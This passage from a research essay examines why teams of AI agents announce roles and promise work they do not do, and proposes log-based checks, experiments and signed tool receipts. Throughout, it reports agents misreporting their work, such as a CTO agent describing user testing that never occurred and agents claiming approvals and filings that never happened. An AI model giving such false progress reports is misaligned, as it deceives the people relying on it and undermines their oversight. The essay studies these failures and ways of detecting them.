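| AI Village | Mostly the agents | A venue search, a phone, outreach results | Chat, computer logs, sent email | Little work on the venue; false reports | Good for single episodes, poor for rates |
| HurumoAI | Its founder | User testing, a faster app | Recorded calls, memory documents, the app | A CTO's report of work nobody had done | Good that it happened; one company, told by its founder |
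| Anthropic's shop | Anthropic | Strict margins, CEO approval of spending | Counts of discounts, refunds and credits | A "strict" CEO that gave money away | Fair; several things changed at once |
| CooperBench | The benchmark, then the agents | Edits to named lines of code | Messages, merged code, tests | Promised code missing after the merge | Strong on pairs against single agents, weak on broken promises |
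| Planner, Executor and Reviewer | Researchers | Little beyond the assigned roles | Messages, submitted answers, verdicts | Small; roles changed the work but not the accuracy of first answers | Strong for mathematics and science problems |
| Anthropic's swarms | Prompts, or nobody | Not published | Merged code, file ownership, flaws found | Unknown | Weak on roles |
| Project Sid | An observing model | Subgoals such as farming | Counts of game actions | Labels based on plans, though actions largely fit them | Fair |
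| TerraLingua | An observing model | Offers of help | Action logs | Labels that require no proof of work | Weak on specialization |
| Cleanup | Researchers, from counts | Nothing | Apples eaten, maps of movement | None for eaters and cleaners | Good, but from one training run |
| Moltbook | Agents or their owners | A kingdom, a church, a strike | Posts and comments only | Few followers or replies | Good on replies, weak on work done elsewhere |
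| Emergence World | Emergence AI | Offers of deals, empty accounts | Full simulator records | Few completed deals; false claims about credits | Good within a run; one published run per town |

Only some of these cases help to explain why agents announce work they don't do. In Project Sid and TerraLingua, any mistake about roles is the observer's, and the Cleanup agents announced nothing. The clearest broken promises and false reports come from the AI Village, HurumoAI, CooperBench and Emergence World. In all four, agents used one kind of action to write free text and another to do the work, and the software didn't require the work to match the text. The gap between text and work has five likely explanations, and more than one can apply to the same episode.

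### One message and many steps

An agent can promise to find a venue in one message. Finding one takes days of searching, writing and following up, and the agent chooses its next action afresh at every step. Suppose that after each step it stays on the job with probability *q*, however far it has got. The probability that it completes a job of *n* steps is then

*q*ⁿ

An agent that stays on task with probability *q* = 0.98 at each step completes 98% of one-step jobs but only 36% of fifty-step jobs, so it leaves most of the long jobs it announces unfinished.

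Real agents don't drift at a constant rate, but o3's venue search and the abandoned projects on Moltbook fit this pattern. The missing bypass check in CooperBench doesn't fit, because it was supposed to be five lines in one file, which an agent can write in a single edit. Drift also can't explain why an agent would report unfinished work as complete, as Ash did with user testing at HurumoAI.

A researcher could isolate the effect of task length by asking agents to promise to send the same hundred invitations. Half would have a tool that sends one email per call, and the other half a tool that sends all hundred at once. If task length causes the broken promises, the agents with the bulk tool should keep their promise far more often.

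Announcements that take little effort can still be useful. In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues found merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs that had a plan in the first turn and in 51.5% of the others. The difference held at most levels of difficulty, though pairs that plan early may also be more careful in other ways.

### Missing tools and missing prompts

Ash is the best evidence that agents fail because they lack the means. It began to do a CTO's work only after the platform added coding to its skills. Its title hadn't changed, so this is close to an experiment, although Ratliff also sent Ash a detailed request at the same time.

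Some agents also need to be prompted before they resume work. HurumoAI's agents needed a trigger for everything they did, and in the AI Village, Sonnet 4.5 needed several automatic messages before it went back to work.

But o3 neglected the venue search even though it had the same tools that Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 used to email venues, so a lack of tools can't explain the difference.

Agents also misjudge what they can do. o3 wrongly announced that it had a phone. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite error in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organization and kept its files in its own container. One agent told the others that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could fetch web pages from its command line.

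A researcher could compare three groups of agents to test whether they leave promised work undone because nothing prompts them to continue or because they forget the promise. After a break, one group would get no message, another would get only a notice that a new session had begun, and the third would get the notice and the text of its own unfinished promise. If agents only need a prompt, the notice alone should be enough. If they resume only when they see the promise, they had probably lost track of it.

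### Notes that record a plan as done

An agent that works for days relies on notes, and it can easily shorten "will email the clubs" to "clubs emailed". In its next session, it has no reason to doubt the note. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. o3's placeholders and the imaginary mailing list in the AI Village come close to showing it, but no published account traces a specific plan that was later recorded as done.

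Agents also make false statements when their notes contain the truth. Ash did this about its imaginary colleagues, and Opus 4.1 did it about the charity that had rejected its tool. In CooperBench, the promise of a bypass check and the false report came from a single run of at most 100 actions, so there was less opportunity for notes to distort anything.

The cleanest test would be to stop an agent halfway through a promised job and copy it. One copy would continue with the full transcript, another with a summary the agent had written, and a third with the same summary plus a list of unfinished promises that the software had copied word for word. Since the copies share the same past, differences in their false reports, over enough repetitions, would have to come from the records they were given.

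### Work that partners cannot see

In CooperBench, the partner of the agent that promised the bypass check couldn't open the file, so it had to trust what that agent said. GPT-5.5 pairs did much better once they could share code. *CoCoBench* (2026) reports a similar result for agents planning physical tasks together in simulation. Messages helped them but only partly made up for the lack of a combined view of the team's situation.

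Isolation explains why false claims go undetected better than it explains why agents make them. Ratliff could look at HurumoAI's app at any time, and Ash still gave a false report about it. In a contract negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its team's lead looked where the approval should have been and found nothing.

Agents often don't check each other's claims, even when they can. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though some agents reran calculations. Agents in the AI Village have occasionally checked such claims. For example, Opus 4.8 looked for the seven comments that DeepSeek-V3.2 had reported posting. Those comments should have been on public pages, which are easier to check than files in another agent's container.

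An experiment could show whether letting agents read each other's work prevents false claims or only exposes them. Pairs of coding agents would keep separate workspaces, but each agent could read its partner's files. The researcher would tell only half of the agents that their partners could read their work. If those agents made fewer false claims, the prospect of being checked would be changing what they write. If both halves made the same number of false claims but the teams caught more of them, access to the files would only be helping partners detect false claims.

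### Titles and professional talk

A model has seen a lot of text by and about executives, so an executive title may lead it to write like an executive without doing the work. Ash's report included the date, percentage and colleagues' names you'd expect from a CTO. Seymour Cash wrote about quarterly targets and margins while approving most requests for leniency. But neither o3, when it took on the venue search, nor the agents in CooperBench had job titles, so agents can make empty announcements without one.

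Role text can also change the work itself. In the three-agent team that Yang and colleagues tested, the Planner mostly stopped giving final answers when its prompt forbade them. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) had agents do chores in a simulated house, with or without a leader named in the prompt. Leaders and followers wrote noticeably different kinds of messages, and teams of three GPT-3.5-turbo agents also finished 9.8% faster with a leader. That gain is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and the 5.3% gain for GPT-4 teams could easily be chance.

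The test by Yang and colleagues removed the agent's title together with its instructions, so it can't show what a title does on its own. A researcher would need to compare four versions of the same agent, scoring messages and tool calls separately: one with only a title, one with only a list of tasks, one with both and one with neither. If a title affects only messages, the agent with just a title should write more like a CTO than the agent with neither, but make the same tool calls.

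A request for a report may matter more than the agent's title. Guo and colleagues write that language models tend to "over-report" and attribute this to training on human feedback. Ash thought Ratliff had asked for a summary, and an agent without a title might also have invented a summary. The same experiment could test this by asking half the agents in each group for a progress report before they had done any work.

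### MAST and the "flake replies"

Other studies have counted related failures, though none measures quite how often agents announce work they do not do. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents and, with the help of expert annotators, developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST. Disobeying the role specification, which means going against the responsibilities or limits of an assigned role, accounts for 1.5% of the failures. A mismatch between reasoning and action, in which an agent does something inconsistent with its reasoning, accounts for 13.2%.

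These figures come from the October 2025 version of the paper, and earlier versions give different ones. The 14 percentages add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found. They don't mean that 13.2% of runs had a mismatch, or that agents broke 13.2% of their promises.

On these figures, agents acted against their own reasoning about nine times as often as they disobeyed their roles. Role disobedience may be rare partly because many frameworks decide in software which agent acts when, which gives agents fewer chances to disobey. The category also misses much of what happened in the cases above. For example, an agent titled CTO that reports user testing that never happened hasn't clearly overstepped its role.

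The mismatch category is closer, but it compares an agent's reasoning with its action. If an agent promises outreach on Monday but edits spreadsheets until Friday, with a good reason for each edit, no single step shows a mismatch. CooperBench's two counts of broken commitments had a similar definition problem.

Researchers noticed agents making empty promises well before agents had their own computers. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two gpt-3.5-turbo agents, one playing a user who gave instructions and the other an assistant who had to supply solutions. Sometimes the assistant promised to do something, often in a reply beginning "I will...", and never followed through. The paper calls this a "flake reply". To prevent it, the prompt told the assistant to begin each answer with "Solution" and to be specific. The paper doesn't report how often flake replies occurred, with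 or without these instructions.

Most of the five explanations don't fit flake replies well. The solution was usually text, such as a few lines of code, so the assistant could have given it in the same message as the promise. The assistant didn't need a long series of steps or notes from an earlier session, and its partner could see everything it wrote. Some instructions may have called for actions that the assistant couldn't take. For the rest, the most likely explanation is that models learn from text in which people often reply to instructions with promises.

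### Agents that kept to their roles

Agents can also follow their roles too closely. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company, Helios Field Services, with five agents in fixed functions such as finance, engineering and operations. They had to deal with an outage at an important customer. The billing system timed the outage against the service agreement, and if the outage lasted past a certain point, the company had to open a credit and a review.

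A decision to hold an approval caused the trouble. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" but left out the decision. The engineering agent worked from that line and dropped the hold altogether, and the operations agent then changed the work order to monitoring. In about the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence, but they "stayed in their lane" and wrote five more reports that repeated the earlier account. The clock remained stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to require the credit and the review.

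A comparison of roles with actions would find little wrong here, because each agent did the job in its prompt. Strange Loop Canon attributes the failure to the agents' reluctance to go beyond their job descriptions. A single agent given the same scenario and starting conditions did not fail, which suggests that the organization caused the failure. But the single agent never had to rely on a colleague's summary. A better test would give a single agent the five agents' record as it stood just before the decisive evidence arrived. If it also left the record uncorrected, the cause would be trust in an existing record, and the job descriptions would matter less.

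The blog post doesn't give the number of runs, and its author tried several scenarios before finding one that produced the failure. In some earlier attempts, all the agents could read one shared document, which the author found made the task too easy. The experiment shows that agents can fail this way, and perhaps that they are more likely to when each sees a different part of the company.

Shekkizhar and colleagues saw something similar with newer models. During a software release, the security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway. The security agent had done its job, but its message could not stop the release.

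### What newer models have changed

Teams of agents now complete much more work than in the original CooperBench tests, where GPT-5 pairs passed 28% of the tasks. After removing the broken tasks, Du and colleagues report 59.1% for the best published pair of equals, 74.4% for the best team with a lead and 79.1% for their own system, Relic. The increase is only partly due to better models, because the newer teams could also share code and the broken tasks no longer counted against them.

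Agents still solve fewer tasks when they split the work. On the 47 tasks that Du and colleagues ran with a single model throughout, an ordinary pair solved 13, half as many as one agent. The ratio was about the same in the original tests.

Strong models cope better with larger teams. When Khatua and colleagues ran 46 tasks with more agents, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. In *CoCoBench*, the average fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, while the small model InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%. The two benchmarks use very different tasks, so the sizes of their declines aren't comparable.

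Newer agents can also use one another's contributions. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents shared a message board while each built a model to predict the output of unknown functions. One agent proposed which inputs affected each other, two others developed models of those effects, and another combined their work with pooled data in the predictor it submitted. This is good evidence of cooperation because the submitted predictor included the other agents' contributions.

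On that message board, agents running on Astra and Sol made commitments more often than agents running on Argon, and the Argon agents gave more orders. Agents that make more commitments can break more of them, so a fair comparison between models needs the share of commitments kept as well as the number broken. In the AI Village, agents preparing the June 2026 event mostly did the tasks they had claimed, but nobody has run the 2025 agents on the same preparations for comparison.

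Some of the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, which ran on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, still claimed approvals and filings that had not happened. Agents also tended to contact others only when the task named the documents those others held. Some final reports listed files as "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. Shekkizhar and colleagues set out to show which failures occur, not how often, so we can't tell from their runs whether newer models make false reports less often than o3 or Ash did.

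## How to check a declared role against the record

An observer has to check every claim the same way to find out whether newer agents make fewer false reports than o3 or Ash. The check requires the team's messages, the complete action log and the artifacts. A developer can use the same check to find out whether a particular agent is doing the job it announced.

### From a claim to a count

The observer starts by listing every role claim, with the agent that made it, the exact words and the time. The time matters because earlier work can't fulfill a later claim, and another agent may take over the job. A keyword search will miss many claims. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of agents' messages for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found only a few, because models refuse in many other words. Similarly,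 an agent can take on outreach without using that word, by writing "leave the clubs to me". So the observer should also read a sample of the messages that the search didn't flag.

Specific promises belong on a separate list, since the observer can mark each one as kept or broken. A promise counts as neither if its condition never came true or if the recipient released the agent from it.

Before looking at who did what, the observer decides which actions and artifacts would fulfill the role. For outreach, an email that reaches a club might count and a spreadsheet of clubs might not. Counting the spreadsheet would also be defensible, but an observer who decides after reading the log can adjust the definition until a favored agent passes. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) studied whether language models in a group chat take on different social roles. To avoid fitting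 the coding rules to the results, El Kandoussi developed them on about 35 pilot runs, froze them, and left the pilot runs out of the results.

The observer then counts these actions for every agent, not only the one that made the claim. Software can do much of the counting. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes checks that require no judgment, such as whether an agent called a certain tool, in what order events happened and whether a file exists. The software can confirm that a call took place by checking only the events cited as evidence, but to confirm that no call took place, it has to search all the recorded calls, and the log must be complete.

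Attempts and results should be counted separately. The AI Village agents that tried to send about 300 emails would have a high count of attempts but a low count of deliveries. Time spent is also a poor stand-in for results. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, the agents that ran longest did not produce the strongest submissions. Attempts still help explain a failure, because an agent whose ten emails all bounced has a different problem from one that wrote none.

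Tracing each artifact to the agent that made it also reveals work by agents that claimed nothing. The observer then looks for an earlier request, since another agent may have delegated the job.

As a last step, raters name each agent's role from its actions, without seeing names, titles or chat. They should be able to choose "no distinct role". Hiding the titles is difficult. Yang and colleagues renamed the role words in the text they gave their labelling model, but they didn't make the wording the same for teams with and without roles, so the model could still infer whether a team had roles. A file called outreach_lead_notes would give a similar hint. Dubois and colleagues recommend that raters also not know what result the researcher expects.

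A coordinator works through chat, so removing the chat from the record would remove the work. Raters can instead look at when the agent sent each message, without seeing its text, and at what the recipients did before and after.

### An example with four agents

In a hypothetical team of four agents, agent A announces, "I will handle outreach." Each agent then takes 50 actions, not counting messages, and 40 of the 200 actions are completed outreach.

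| Agent | Declared role | Completed outreach | Share of all outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outreach | 6 | 15% |
| B | None | 22 | 55% |
| C | None | 8 | 20% |
| D | None | 4 | 10% |

A also wrote 60 of the agents' 100 messages about outreach but did 15% of the work. An equal share of each would have been 25%. A made 10 specific promises in total and kept 3.

It would be easy to conclude that A avoided outreach, but six is not an especially low number. Suppose that each of the 40 outreach actions was equally likely to come from any of the four agents. The probability that A did six or fewer is then

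P(X ≤ 6) = Σ C(40, *k*) (¼)^*k* (¾)^(40−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 6, ≈ 0.096

An agent with no tendency to avoid outreach would therefore do this little of it about 10% of the time. The probability would fall below the customary 5% only if A had done five or fewer.

The counts are much stronger evidence that A was not the main outreach worker. If each outreach action had an even chance of being A's, the probability that A would do six or fewer would be about 4 in a million. B did most of the outreach, and B's lead is also unlikely to be luck. If each action were equally likely to come from any of the four agents, the probability that one of them would do 22 or more would be about 1 in 5,000.

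A's 30% record on promises is less informative. With only ten promises, the 95% interval for A's underlying rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The observer would also need to know how many promises the other agents kept.

A's 60 messages may have been work too, if they led B to send most of its emails.

The calculation for A also treats each action as a separate decision, but agents often do related actions in bursts. An agent that has just opened a list of clubs may email several of them in a row because the list is still in its prompt. If every decision to do outreach led to two emails, there were only 20 decisions, and A made 3 of them. With equal shares, A would make three or fewer about 23% of the time, which further weakens the case that A avoided outreach. B's 11 of 20 would remain unusual, since some agent would make 11 or more in only about 1.6% of cases. But if B sent all 22 emails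 with one script, they reflect a single decision. B still did the work, but one decision is little evidence of whether B would do it again.

Repeating the run helps more than refining the calculation. The developer could have A announce the role in half of the runs and C announce it in the other half. If B does most of the outreach either way, the announcement has little influence on who does the work.

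### Log analysis as a standard

Evaluators have begun to argue that checking logs should be routine. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) urge evaluators to study an agent's inputs, steps and outputs instead of reporting only whether it passed. They recommend first deciding what the analysis should establish, then checking that the log contains the information needed. They also recommend that evaluators compare their labels with human judgments and measure how the labels relate to success.

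How much evidence is enough depends on the purpose of the check. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a database. A few confirmed cases are enough to show a danger, so the evaluator should worry most about missing one. To estimate how a behavior affects success, the evaluator must limit both missed cases and false alarms. Likewise, when checking roles, a single false report such as Ash's can't establish how often false reports occur.

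Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average rate at which 13 models succeeded on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They also found in the logs that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to let a customer talk it into breaking the policy, though the two had similar scores.

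This approach is meant for judging benchmark scores, and the airline example has only one agent in each conversation. The approach can explain why a run failed, but it doesn't show how a team split the work. To see that, an observer has to add the counts for each agent. Tools for searching the logs already exist, including Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK government's AI Security Institute worked on with the company Meridian Labs. The institute points out that transcripts can show whether an agent misreports its progress.

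### Which actions contributed to the result

Counting actions gives a useful email and a pointless one the same weight. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure which actions mattered. They placed teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment in an online role-playing game. In one task, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and five sticks and a bead make the magic staff that a wizard needs.

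The measure starts from the action that achieved the goal, in this case making the staff. A language model then goes back through the game one round at a time and picks out the earlier actions that helped to make a later useful action possible. If T is the set of all actions and C the set of contributing ones, the team's score is

CCE = |C| / |T|

where CCE stands for causal collaboration effectiveness. In one run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44%. The score for a single agent *i* uses only that agent's actions:

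PAC*ᵢ* = |C ∩ T*ᵢ*| / |T*ᵢ*|

Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four main models, had an average team score of 0.320, from which Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of all actions contributed to success. The average is low largely because every failed task scores zero by definition, and Gemini failed 48% of them. When its teams succeeded, about 61% of their actions contributed.

The zeros also make the measure unsuitable for checking promises in a team that fails. A lumberjack that delivered every log it promised would get the same score as one that did nothing.

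Shu and colleagues also describe the score as an upper limit, because the language model counts any action that was even somewhat helpful. Messages count as actions too, so an agent can score well for announcements that the model rates as helpful. To compare what agents say with what they do, an observer should recalculate the score without messages. A human rater agreed with the model on 69 of 84 judgments, which is reasonable but leaves room for error in a small team.

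A single agent's score is also easy to misread because it measures the useful share of that agent's own actions, not its share of the team's work. An agent that took two useful actions and then stopped would score 100%. The score doesn't show whether a teammate could have done the same work either, which is closer to what Mao and Perrault tested when they put each cook in the kitchen alone.

### Differences that last

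An agent may do most of the outreach in the morning and none in the afternoon. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests whether differences between agents persist. In the main experiments, ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden number. They can't talk to one another, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total tends to swing above and below the target, so the group benefits when agents behave differently.

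Riedl subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess and fits three statistical models to the results:

- m₀ includes only changes from round to round that affect the whole group.
- m₁ adds a constant for each agent, so that one can guess consistently higher than another.
- m₂ adds a separate trend for each agent, so that agents can also change at different speeds.

If m₁ fits significantly better than m₀, the agents differ consistently in how high they guess. If m₂ fits significantly better than m₁, they also change at different rates. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. More groups showed such differences when each agent had a persona (a short description of an invented person's job and personality), and still more did when the prompt also asked agents to consider what the others might do. But the groups' success rates did not differ significantly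 between the prompts, so consistent differences between agents don't necessarily help the group.

In the outreach example, an observer could divide each agent's 50 actions into five blocks of ten and test whether B did more outreach than the others throughout. If nearly all of B's 22 outreach actions were in the first three blocks, B did not have a lasting outreach role. Riedl's models are for continuous quantities, so the observer would need a version for counts.

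Riedl's test doesn't use what agents say about their roles, so a positive result doesn't show that any agent did the job it announced. An agent that always guesses high would count as different even if the habit served no purpose. The evidence also comes from a single game in which every agent does the same kind of work, whereas a real team with several kinds of work would need a separate measure for each. Because Riedl counts a group as differentiated if either of two comparisons is significant at the 5% level, up to about 10% of groups with no real differences could qualify by chance.

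### Wrong labels in the log

All these methods depend on the log linking each action to the right agent. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examined 944 problems reported to 21 open-source projects for building or running teams of agents. Of these, 36 concerned roles, and in 6 the software had stored wrong role labels in its logs or chat history even though the agents had run correctly. For example, the framework AutoGen recorded messages from an agent that stood in for the user as if they came from the assistant.

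"Role" in such a log usually means a technical tag for the source of a message, not a job title, so an observer who sorts messages by that tag will credit the wrong agent. Other reports describe agents using tools meant for a teammate, events from several agents mixed together, and some agents' contributions missing from the final record. In the outreach example, if the software had logged ten of B's emails under A's name, A would appear to have done 16 outreach actions and B only 12.

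Rehman and colleagues counted complaints, not faulty logs, so their figures don't show how often logs credit the wrong agent. A developer can test for this before the run by having each agent create a file containing its own name and checking whether the log credits the right agent. After the run, each agent's sent-mail folder provides a second record.

Labels that researchers add later can also be wrong. In most of El Kandoussi's groups, one member was a discontinued model that returned only error messages, and two labelling models flagged messages in which other agents seemed to respond to its absence. A human who read 609 of the 13,786 messages found that the labelling models had wrongly counted messages that only tagged everyone in the chat. After El Kandoussi removed these, 13 responses remained in the 21 main runs. In eight of them an agent only noted the absence, in two it took over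 the missing model's tasks, and in three it reassigned them.

El Kandoussi suggests that such responses give a group some protection when an agent fails. But the study coded only messages, so an agent counted as "taking over" a task if it said it would do it, and nobody checked whether the task got done.

### Making claims easier to check

Developers can avoid much of this work by having agents make claims that are easy to check. Instead of "I will handle outreach," an agent could write "By 3 p.m. I will email the 25 clubs in clubs.csv and list the delivery results in sent.csv." Anyone on the team can then open sent.csv. CooperBench found that teammates confirmed such claims in its successful splits, and a confirmation shows that somebody has read the claim.

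*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs a tool issues a signed receipt for each call, recording the time, the number of results and a digital fingerprint of the input and output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. On a benchmark of 1,800 responses, two thirds of which contained errors that Basu had inserted, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts. When an outside agent's tool calls left no receipts, the system opened the web addresses that the agent cited and caught 78.4% of the invented addresses. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to detect than inserted ones.

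Basu designed the receipts for a single assistant, and the published format has no field for the name of the agent that made the call. A team would need to add that field, because otherwise agent A could cite a receipt for an email that agent B sent. A receipt also doesn't show whether an email later bounced.

A task lock reserves a job for one agent and stops the others from starting it. It could have prevented the duplicate guides that agents wrote for the AI Village's event in June 2026. But a lock records only that an agent has claimed a job. If o3 had held a lock on the venue search in 2025, the other agents could not have emailed any venues.

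Locks should therefore expire. A claim might lapse after two hours unless the agent attaches a receipt or a file that shows new work. A message reporting good progress should not be enough, since Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised progress during its unproductive stretch in the Village. Two hours is reasonable for a web page, but an agent waiting for a venue to reply may have nothing new to show for days, so its claim could run until the date it has promised to follow up.
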